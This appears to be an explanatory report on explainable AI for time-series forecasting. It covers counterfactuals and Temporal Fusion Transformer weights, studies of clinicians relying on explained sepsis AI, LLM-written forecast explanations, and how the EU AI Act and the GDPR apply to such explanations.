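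With hundreds of series, trying each one in turn is slow. A faster version starts from a random selection of series and changes it step by step to reduce

max(0, 0.95 − p)² + λ × max(0, k − 3)

Here p is the probability of the desired label and k is the number of copied series, so the second term penalizes explanations where k exceeds three.

Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE on supercomputer records with 839 series each. In one case, a classifier had correctly detected a memory leak. Replacing two series, both counts of memory allocations, changed the label to healthy. SHAP listed 187 features for the same record, without indicating how many to consider. One of the two series CoMTE identified counted unusually large allocations, which a leak does not always cause. The researchers took this as a sign that their training data were biased.

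Although each copied series is real, combining it with current data may produce an unrealistic scenario. For example, a digester's temperature from last March might be impossible with today's steam flow. In another test by Ates and colleagues, a model's output changed only when CoMTE copied six related network measurements together.

Zhang and colleagues kept the search for similar records but left out the copying. The past cases they retrieve are therefore complete and realistic, but each one can differ from the present in every sensor reading. An operator sees a case where the kappa number was on target but does not learn which differences would have changed the forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a counterfactual would normally identify a minimal set of changes.

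### What the five operators preferred

The operators tried the prototype at their plant in February 2024. They explored the display, answered five questions about it, investigated one forecast and filled in a survey. Four of the five operators said the two explanations together had best improved their understanding of the model's predictions. Asked in the survey which explanation had helped them find out what to adjust, three chose the counterfactuals and one chose both.

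The high scores for understanding are hard to interpret because the prototype had wrong sensor names, both in the model and on the screen. The researchers noticed too late to correct them and asked the operators to treat the display as a mock-up. All five operators still gave themselves six out of seven for understanding the importance scores. They may well have understood the purpose of such a chart, but they could not have used this one to judge whether the model relied on the right sensors. The researchers give one example of their five questions, which is when the kappa number was lowest. It tests whether a person can read a graph rather than whether they understand the model.

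Every operator saw both explanations, so the study had no comparison group working with the forecast alone. Nearly all of them made heavy use of the panel for comparing current and past readings, and some relied mainly on past cases. They already did something similar with their own graphs, so a better search tool for the plant's archive might have given them much of the benefit without any explanation of a model. To find out whether the explanations improve decisions, researchers would need a controlled experiment like those run with clinicians.

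Some operators were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings, but close matches on many sensors are rare. If a past hour had an even chance of matching the present on each of 20 unrelated sensors, all 20 would match in about one hour every 120 years. Real sensors are related, so matches are more common. Even so, a search that treats all sensors alike will often return cases that look wrong to an expert.

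The operators also asked for more context, such as the date of each case, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time. This information matters because the reason for a good result may not be in the sensor data. If the mill was using a different kind of wood that week, copying that week's settings might not work today.

Another weakness, which the study does not discuss, is that the display shows only past cases in which the kappa number was on target. Suppose the archive holds 50 similar situations. In 40 of them operators raised the temperature, and the kappa number reached the target zone 10 times. In the other 10 they left the temperature alone, and it reached the zone 5 times. Two thirds of the successes followed a rise in temperature, so most of the five cases on the screen would probably show a rise, although leaving the temperature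 alone had twice the success rate. Showing similar cases that missed the target would help operators avoid choosing the less successful action.

The survey covered only five operators from one plant, so it is best read as feedback on a design. It supports using past cases, which match how operators already work, more strongly than it supports the importance bars.

### How the forecaster weights its inputs

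TFT calculates the scores in the importance bars while making the forecast, without using SHAP or a deletion test. Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced TFT in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019). They argued that standard post-hoc methods such as SHAP explain time series poorly because these methods ignore the order of the values, so they built the importance scores into the forecaster.

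At each time step, TFT turns every sensor reading into a list of numbers. A small network reads all the lists and gives each sensor a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Another small network processes each sensor's list separately. TFT then adds up the results:

combined input at time t = Σ over sensors j of (weight of j at time t) × (processed reading of j at time t)

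The later layers receive only this sum, so a sensor with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to it. This is the best argument for treating the weights as importance scores. The weights also improve the forecasts. When Lim and colleagues replaced them with weights that stayed the same in every situation, one measure of error rose by 4.1% on average.

However, a weight is only a share of the total. Three of Lim and colleagues' datasets had just one input that stayed constant over time, such as a customer's identity. TFT gave it a weight of 1.000 every time, and would have done so even if the input were useless.

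A sensor with a large weight does not always have a large effect on the forecast either. Suppose one sensor would raise the forecast by 1 kappa unit at full weight and another by 10, and the later layers add the two contributions. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first sensor adds 0.8 units and the second adds 2. The chart would rank the first sensor higher even though the second has the larger effect, and it would not show whether either one raised or lowered the forecast.

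A sensor can also affect the forecast through the weights of other sensors, because the network that sets the weights takes every sensor's reading as input. For example, a valve reading might determine which of two thermometers the network uses. The valve's own weight could be almost zero, yet a change in its reading would switch the forecast from one thermometer to the other.

A shop manager could easily misread the weights from Lim and colleagues' grocery data as showing that the day of the week hardly matters. The day had a median weight of only 0.7% among the past inputs and 6.5% among the inputs known in advance. But the forecaster also drew on sales from the same day in earlier weeks, so it could learn the weekly pattern without being told which day it was.

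When Hertel and colleagues tested SHAPformer on artificial load data, they also compared TFT's weights with the known correct shares of importance. TFT produces one set of weights for past inputs and another for future inputs. Neither set resembled the correct shares, nor did any weighted sum of the two, and TFT assigned some importance to both noise inputs. This was probably not because TFT had learned the data poorly, since its forecasts were as accurate as those of an ordinary Transformer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TFT, because the correct shares were Shapley values of the formula used to generate the data, which TFT's weights are not designed to estimate. But a user who read the weights as shares of influence would have been misled.

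*Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) says explainability may be the Temporal Fusion Transformer's key advantage in forecasting river flow. The model gave rainfall the most weight, as a hydrologist would expect. It had three sources of rainfall data and gave one more weight than the other two. That ranking is weak evidence that the source is better, because a model can divide weight among similar inputs in many ways without losing accuracy.

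### The dispute over attention

TFT also has attention weights, which determine how much each time step contributes to the forecast for a future step. An ordinary Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses its own version of the data, so a high weight in one need not mean the same as a high weight in another. Lim and colleagues made all the heads share one version, averaged their weights, and used a single attention layer to make the weights interpretable.

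Researchers who study language have argued since 2019 about whether such weights explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based importance measure was only about 0.37. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was".

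This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from surrounding words before it applies attention. A high weight on "waste" may therefore reflect other words in the sentence. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlations convincing but objected to the replaced weights, because no trained network had produced them. They trained complete networks that made the same predictions with different attention, although the differences were less extreme.

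They also tested whether the original weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The table shows how well this network detected diabetes from hospital notes. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Attention of the original network | 0.753 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 |
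| Attention of the network trained to differ | 0.503 |
| Equal weights for all words | 0.404 |

The original attention had clearly identified informative words. But the network trained to have different attention weights made almost the same predictions, so the original weights were not the only ones that could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one.

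In TFT, the mixing problem affects the attention weights but not the sensor weights. A recurrent layer combines information from different time steps before the attention calculation, so a high attention weight at ten o'clock may partly reflect what happened at nine. TFT applies the sensor weights before any mixing, although they have the other weaknesses described above.

Recent forecasting work supports using attention as an explanation in a model designed to keep its inputs separate. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built *CVTA* for irregular records, such as those from intensive care. It applies attention to each variable's latest value and recent slope instead of to a mixed history. They report that the weights passed attention-erasure tests, a form of deletion test, and conclude that the weights are faithful. The attention patterns also agreed with domain knowledge, which is weaker evidence.

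The evidence from larger language models is less favourable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes work by Michel and colleagues, who found that removing some heads with high attention weights had almost no effect, while some heads that seemed minor were critical. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

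Attention weights may not help users even when they agree with other importance measures. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) had people use attention-based explanations on tasks where the weights and those measures agreed well, and found the explanations unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance.

The pulp-mill researchers could test their importance bars by using the step of CoMTE they left out, which copies a sensor's readings from a past case into the current input and runs the forecaster again. They could do this with one of the five past cases, first for the top-ranked sensor and then for a low-ranked one, and compare how much the forecast changes. If it hardly changed for the top-ranked sensor, operators would have reason to doubt the bar chart. If copying readings from one or two sensors brought the forecast into the target zone, operators would also have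 far fewer differences to investigate.

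## Clinicians' trust in explained sepsis predictions

Most of the pulp-mill operators said that explanations helped them understand the model's forecasts, but nobody measured whether they then ran the process better. Arguments for explaining AI often assume that they would. These arguments usually hold that people reject advice they cannot understand, and that explaining the advice leads them to understand it, trust it and make better decisions.

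Trust improves decisions only when the advice is right. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts of whether a patient will become seriously ill are right. A doctor who follows them all makes 80 right decisions. A doctor who follows the 80 right forecasts and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones makes 90. If an explanation persuades the second doctor to follow every forecast, trust rises but right decisions fall to 80. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following right forecasts and overriding wrong ones. Over-reliance is following wrong forecasts, and under-reliance is ignoring right ones.

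### A sepsis alarm that clinicians ignored

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) report about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard laboratory test, takes at least eight hours. Early-warning models therefore estimate the risk of sepsis from information available sooner, such as heart rate, blood pressure and quicker blood tests.

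Missing a case delays treatment, while false alarms take attention away from other patients who need it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. A model that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 950 raises 230 alarms, of which 190 are false. A hospital can lower the alarm threshold to catch some of the remaining ten, but this will also cause more false alarms.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic Sepsis Module, an alarm built into a widely used patient-record system. All six ignored it, complaining that it was often wrong and too late. One emergency doctor said relying on it would usually put the department three to four hours behind. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 87%, apparently meaning that 87% of alarms were false. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to every alarm, even if treatment had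 already begun.

Four of the six also said the risk score was hard to interpret, but only one of them knew that the module already listed how much each factor contributed to the score. A more visible explanation might have addressed this complaint, but it would not have made a late alarm arrive earlier. The interviews therefore only partly support the claim that people reject AI because they cannot understand it.

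The researchers then built a prototype called SepsisLab, which uses an LSTM to forecast the risk of sepsis four hours ahead. When laboratory results are missing, it fills the gaps with many sets of plausible values and makes a forecast for each set. It uses the spread of these forecasts to measure uncertainty and shows it as a band around the risk curve. SepsisLab then estimates how much each missing test would narrow the band. If a lactate test would reduce the spread from 20 percentage points to 8, and a white-cell count only to 15, it recommends the lactate test first. Clinicians can also select a test to see how its result might change the forecast. This counterfactual involves a test they can still order, whereas ForecastCF edits past readings.

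On past patient records, the laboratory tests that SepsisLab recommended made its predictions more accurate. The AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk than one without, was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that SepsisLab selected, and 0.90 with all of them. More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better treatment, and the user study did not measure clinicians' decisions. The same six clinicians each explored the prototype for about half an hour. They all liked it, but the researchers had designed it around their complaints.

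### Higher ratings, the same decisions

Studies that measured decisions have mostly dealt with treatment. Doctors treating sepsis must choose how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make these choices for four past patients. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five most influential inputs. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of five treatments instead of the chart.

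Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than as text alone. They also said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation. Without any advice, they had chosen the same treatment as the AI 33% of the time. Each of these percentages comes from only 24 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the types of advice in the same order, so growing familiarity may have contributed to the higher ratings.

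The SHAP chart could not have given clinicians the understanding they needed. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended the treatment with the best estimated outcome for each group. The chart showed why a patient belonged to a group, but not why the treatment suited that group. It explained even the grouping only indirectly, because the SHAP scores came from separate classifiers trained to reproduce it. One doctor asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, should favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart had no information about that, but it still raised the average ratings.

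A larger experiment also found that explanations had little effect on decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with feature importance scores. The AI recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with or without an explanation. These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether they agreed with it.

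Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. This weakens the evidence from SepsisLab and the pulp mill, where the researchers relied mainly on what users said.

### Spotting unsafe advice

Neither of these treatment studies could measure appropriate reliance, because nobody knew which doses were best. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, avoided this problem by inventing advice that most specialists would consider unsafe. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses, then could change the doses after seeing the AI's advice. For two of the patients, the advice was to give an extreme overdose or underdose.

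Doctors said they would stop the unsafe advice in 83% of cases and the safe advice in 29%. The paper's abstract states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes doctors who did not stop it and asked for a senior opinion. The results show that doctors can recognise extreme errors, especially after committing to a dose of their own. They don't show that explanations helped, because every recommendation came with four of them:

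- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases with the most influence on the AI's training

In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They made an average of 962 fixations, or brief pauses of the gaze, on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group, so there is no clear sign that the doctors used the explanations to find out what was wrong. They also didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe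 advice. They may have already known that the dose was wrong.

Clinicians can miss less obvious errors in AI advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, on psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In a third, outside medicine, explained advice influenced people more than unexplained advice, but poor explanations influenced them as much as good ones. This suggests that having an explanation reassured people and that they paid less attention to its content.

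Festor and colleagues also cite medical-imaging studies in which explanations did not help doctors identify biased models. Prendin and colleagues did use SHAP to identify the faulty glucose model, but they examined thousands of predictions together and knew how glucose should respond to insulin. A doctor who sees one explanation at a bedside is much less likely to notice such a fault.

### Improving on poor advice

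Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how doctors respond to advice that is often wrong. Their model finds 100 similar moments in the records of past patients, groups them by treatment and compares the death rates. For 6,928 other patients, the model's choices appeared better overall than those of the doctors who treated them. The model's choices appeared slightly worse in some kinds of complex cases, but that difference could be due to chance.

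The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians four to six complex cases each. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output. Each physician received one type of advice and made one decision without advice. The table shows how often they chose a treatment with the specialists' highest rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

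| Advice | Top-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the single recommendation made better decisions than those who got no advice, though the difference was not statistically significant, and significantly better decisions than those who saw a list of options to avoid. Had they trusted the recommendation completely, their decisions would have been much worse than with no advice. The researchers had expected the less direct formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more freedom to think, but found no such benefit.

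Seeing the recommended plan increased the share of physicians who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%. The increase was similar for good and poor recommendations, which suggests some over-reliance. But when the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a plan one step away from it, for example by keeping the recommended fluids and adding a vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

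Adjusting a recommendation works only if a good treatment is close to it, as it often was in these cases. It would not have helped a doctor whose AI recommended the wrong approach entirely. The results show that counting advice as either followed or overridden misses some of its effect. In the 2023 study by Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, half of the 24 clinicians also accepted parts of a recommendation, such as the drug but not the dose.

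This experiment compared formats of advice, not explanations of a model, so it can't show whether explaining the recommendation would have helped. It does show that greater trust doesn't always accompany better decisions. Some physicians wrote that the advice made them reconsider the patient, which can be useful even when the advice is wrong.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations can be more useful for thinking about the patient than for judging the AI. In the study, 25 doctors in specialist training talked through complex sepsis cases with different kinds of AI information. Learning that most clinicians had treated similar patients in the same way led many participants to question their first choice. Once they were open to alternatives, a list of the patient's unusual features helped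 them revise their assessment. The study did not measure whether the revised decisions were better.

Expertise may also affect whether an explanation helps. Nagendran and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations improved accuracy only among people who were not experts in the task. An X-ray explanation can point to a place in the image for the reader to examine. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations readers can verify encourage such checks. A SHAP score for blood pressure is harder to check, because a doctor can confirm the reading but not the weight the model gave it.

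A confidence score is easier to read but can cause over-reliance. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested AI advice on breast cancer with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. A confidence score helps only if it is high when the advice is right and low when the advice is wrong, and if users still check advice that has a high score.

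Trust can exceed people's confidence in their own work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 8.8 for an AI with explanations and 7.3 for one without, while their confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. The paper interprets the ratings and participants' comments as strong signs of misplaced trust. The ratings alone can't show that the trust was misplaced, because high trust would be reasonable if the explained AI were more accurate than the participants.

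Some clinicians do not want a detailed explanation. The developers in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) had expected to need SHAP or a similar method for an AI that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians instead regularly used a graph of the model's predictions for successive five-second windows. When the AI gave one infant a 76% risk, they concluded that the risk was low. The developers saw this as a success because the clinicians had considered the AI's prediction without deferring to it. This is evidence that the clinicians judged independently, but not that they relied on the AI appropriately, because the disagreement doesn't show who was right.

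Few of these studies test explanations of time-series forecasts. SepsisLab forecasts risk from a series of measurements, but its evaluation collected only opinions. The sepsis treatment studies showed doctors how patients had changed over time, then asked them to choose a treatment. The sleep study concerned events that had already happened, and the skin, X-ray and breast-cancer studies did not involve time-series forecasts. A direct test would show clinicians a mix of right and wrong sepsis forecasts and give only half of the clinicians explanations. Researchers could then compare how often each group followed the right forecasts and overrode the wrong ones.

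### Explanations written by language models

Outside medicine, some researchers have tried to make forecast explanations easier to understand by having language models write them. A SHAP output such as "lag_1: +0.23" means little to a householder, but a language model can explain from it that high electricity use last week has raised this week's forecast. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this for forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use.

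The researchers combined four forecasters with SHAP scores, LIME scores or neither, then had three language models write explanations from eight kinds of prompt. After excluding combinations that did not apply, they had 660 explanations of forecasts for just three weeks. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and no householders or engineers graded them. The table shows the average scores, excluding one forecaster without SHAP or LIME scores.

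| Scores given to the writer | Accuracy | Value to lay readers | Value to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Adding SHAP or LIME scores improved only the explanations' value to experts, and only slightly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters far more than the explanation method. A more worrying interpretation is that a language model could write explanations that graders found almost as good when it was given the inputs and the forecast but not how much each input had contributed. It could still use common knowledge, such as the fact that heating raises electricity use in winter. High grades are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the forecaster. The accuracy score doesn't establish this either, because it measures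 agreement with the information in the prompt.

The choice of graders also casts doubt on the ranking of the writers. DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average score of 4.66, followed by GPT-4o with 4.29 and Llama-3 with 3.90. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders, and the other was closely related to GPT-4o. Language models tend to score text from their own family higher, and Llama-3 was the only writer without a grader from its family. Averaging the two graders' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it. All three writers are also much less capable than current models.

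SARIMAX is a traditional statistical forecaster whose coefficients people can read directly. Surprisingly, explanations of its forecasts scored lower than explanations of forecasts from three machine-learning models, two of which had a lower R². The researchers call this an interpretability paradox. By their description, however, the prompts contained the forecast, the inputs and measures of accuracy, but not the coefficients. If the language models never saw the coefficients, the low scores don't show whether a readable forecaster is easier to explain.

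Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the explanations but not whether they help people make better decisions. They note that explanation quality and decision quality are often only weakly related, because people may rely too much on an explanation that sounds confident.

The same concern applies to written explanations of market forecasts. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (Mundhra, dos Santos and Benedikt, 2026) presents a system that explains forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index and of freight prices. The system identifies the factors that analysts usually cited in past reports, such as unemployment or inflation. A language model then looks for current evidence on those factors and uses it to justify the forecast. The explanations were nearly as readable, consistent and persuasive as those of human analysts.

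Requiring evidence for each claim should reduce invented facts, but it does not make the explanation faithful to the forecaster. The system receives a forecast and finds evidence to support it, without examining how the forecaster produced it. If the forecast had been for a fall in share prices instead of a rise, the system would have looked for evidence of a fall, and on most days an analyst could find some evidence for either. An investor could therefore receive equally persuasive explanations for right and wrong forecasts.

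## What European law asks of forecasts used in high-risk decisions

European Union law requires some organisations to explain the automated systems they build or use, so an explanation that merely sounds right can also be a legal problem. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data and gives people rights over automated decisions about them. Neither law specifies SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method, so companies, authorities and courts have to work out which explanations are good enough.

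### When a forecaster counts as high-risk

The AI Act's duties to explain outputs apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is that the system is a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an independent body must assess that product. The second is that the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or safety in the electricity supply.

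A sepsis alarm would normally fall under the product route. Annex I lists the EU's medical-device law, so an alarm sold as a medical device is high-risk if that law requires it to be independently assessed. The same applies to a glucose forecaster that recommends insulin doses.

What European law asks of a power-grid forecaster depends on whether the forecaster is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers their health and safety. Its preamble excludes systems meant solely to improve performance, assist users or control quality where safety is not at stake.

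In the European Commission's draft examples from May 2026, a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The TransnetBW load forecasts would probably not be high-risk either. But the Commission appears to treat a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. A forecasting system can also be a safety component itself, as in the Commission's example of one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

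The boundary is still uncertain. In another example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could disturb the electricity supply, but excludes the forecasting system because its link to harm is indirect. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes components whose failure endangers people. The examples are not binding and predate the amended definition. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

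### Information and oversight for the people using a system

The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For a sepsis alarm, the instructions would state how accurate it is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients.

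The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require a method such as SHAP. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* nevertheless lists explainability techniques among the practices that help providers comply. They could be useful. A nurse who sees that a high risk score rests mainly on one blood test can check whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. A counterfactual could show her that a normal result would have kept the score below the alarm threshold. But performance figures, unlike either explanation, would reveal that the alarm usually comes hours too late, which was a main complaint about Epic's sepsis alarm.

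The requirement that a provider's instructions be "correct" gives users some protection against unfaithful explanations. For example, instructions that described the weights in a Temporal Fusion Transformer as each sensor's share of influence on the forecast would be incorrect. But the requirement does not cover every chart that later appears on the screen.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and they must be aware of the danger of over-reliance. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpretation, which could include an importance chart. But in the sepsis-treatment studies, explanations raised doctors' opinions of the advice without clearly changing their decisions, so a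 chart alone is poor evidence of effective oversight. A provider could produce better evidence by testing how many wrong forecasts staff override.

### A right that excludes both examples

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

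The right in Article 86 covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists the excluded systems as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If an operator cuts a household's power on the advice of a grid-safety system, the householder therefore cannot use Article 86. A patient cannot use it either if the sepsis alarm is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right could apply if the alarm also had a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

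Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In an opinion article, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could help if a bank employee rejects someone's loan application after reading an AI system's output.

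### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the new dates for the two examples, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| | Grid-safety component | Sepsis alarm sold as a medical device |
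|---|---|---|
| Route to high-risk status | Annex III use | Annex I product |
| Articles 13 and 14 apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | No | Only if it also has an Annex III use |

Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind anyone. The EU did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

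Some forecasting systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market by the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alarm in 2029 that is not subject to Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to the amended law reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

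Medical devices may also be subject to lighter requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements, possibly including those in Articles 13 and 14, because product law already provides equal or better protection.

### The customer with good credit who was refused

The GDPR right already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

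The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, but it indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was insufficient. The agency supplied nothing more, yet the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

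The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court's main reason was that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand why it went against them.

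Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court also said that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but it left that decision to the Vienna court. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the Court allowed but did not require.

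The judgment does not interpret the AI Act. It would not help an engineer who wants an explanation of a regional load forecast, because that forecast is not a decision about an individual. It also does not establish a right to an explanation of a sepsis forecast when a doctor actually makes the decision.

### What each method would tell a loan applicant

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. They argued that such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change, without requiring a company to reveal its whole model. The judgment strengthens this argument, but a single counterfactual can leave out a lot.

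Suppose a bank forecasts each applicant's balance in six months and automatically refuses a loan if the result is below zero:

forecast = savings + 6 × (monthly income − monthly spending) − postcode deduction

One applicant has €600 in savings, earns €2,000 a month and spends all of it. The bank deducts €800 because of her postcode, so her forecast is −€200. The bank could truthfully tell her that spending €34 less a month would have changed the result. She can easily understand this, and if the bank has overstated her spending, she has grounds to contest the decision.

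But the counterfactual leaves out the postcode, the factor she might most want to challenge. Without the postcode deduction, her forecast would have been €600. The Court requires an explanation to show which personal data the company used, so this counterfactual would probably not be enough by itself.

Shapley values could reveal the deduction. Suppose the reference is an applicant with €1,000 in savings, an income of €2,100, spending of €2,000, no deduction and a forecast of €1,600. The scores are then −€800 for the postcode, −€600 for income, −€400 for savings and zero for spending. But if the bank chose a reference applicant from the same postcode, the postcode would also score zero. The applicant also could not learn from the scores what would have changed the decision.

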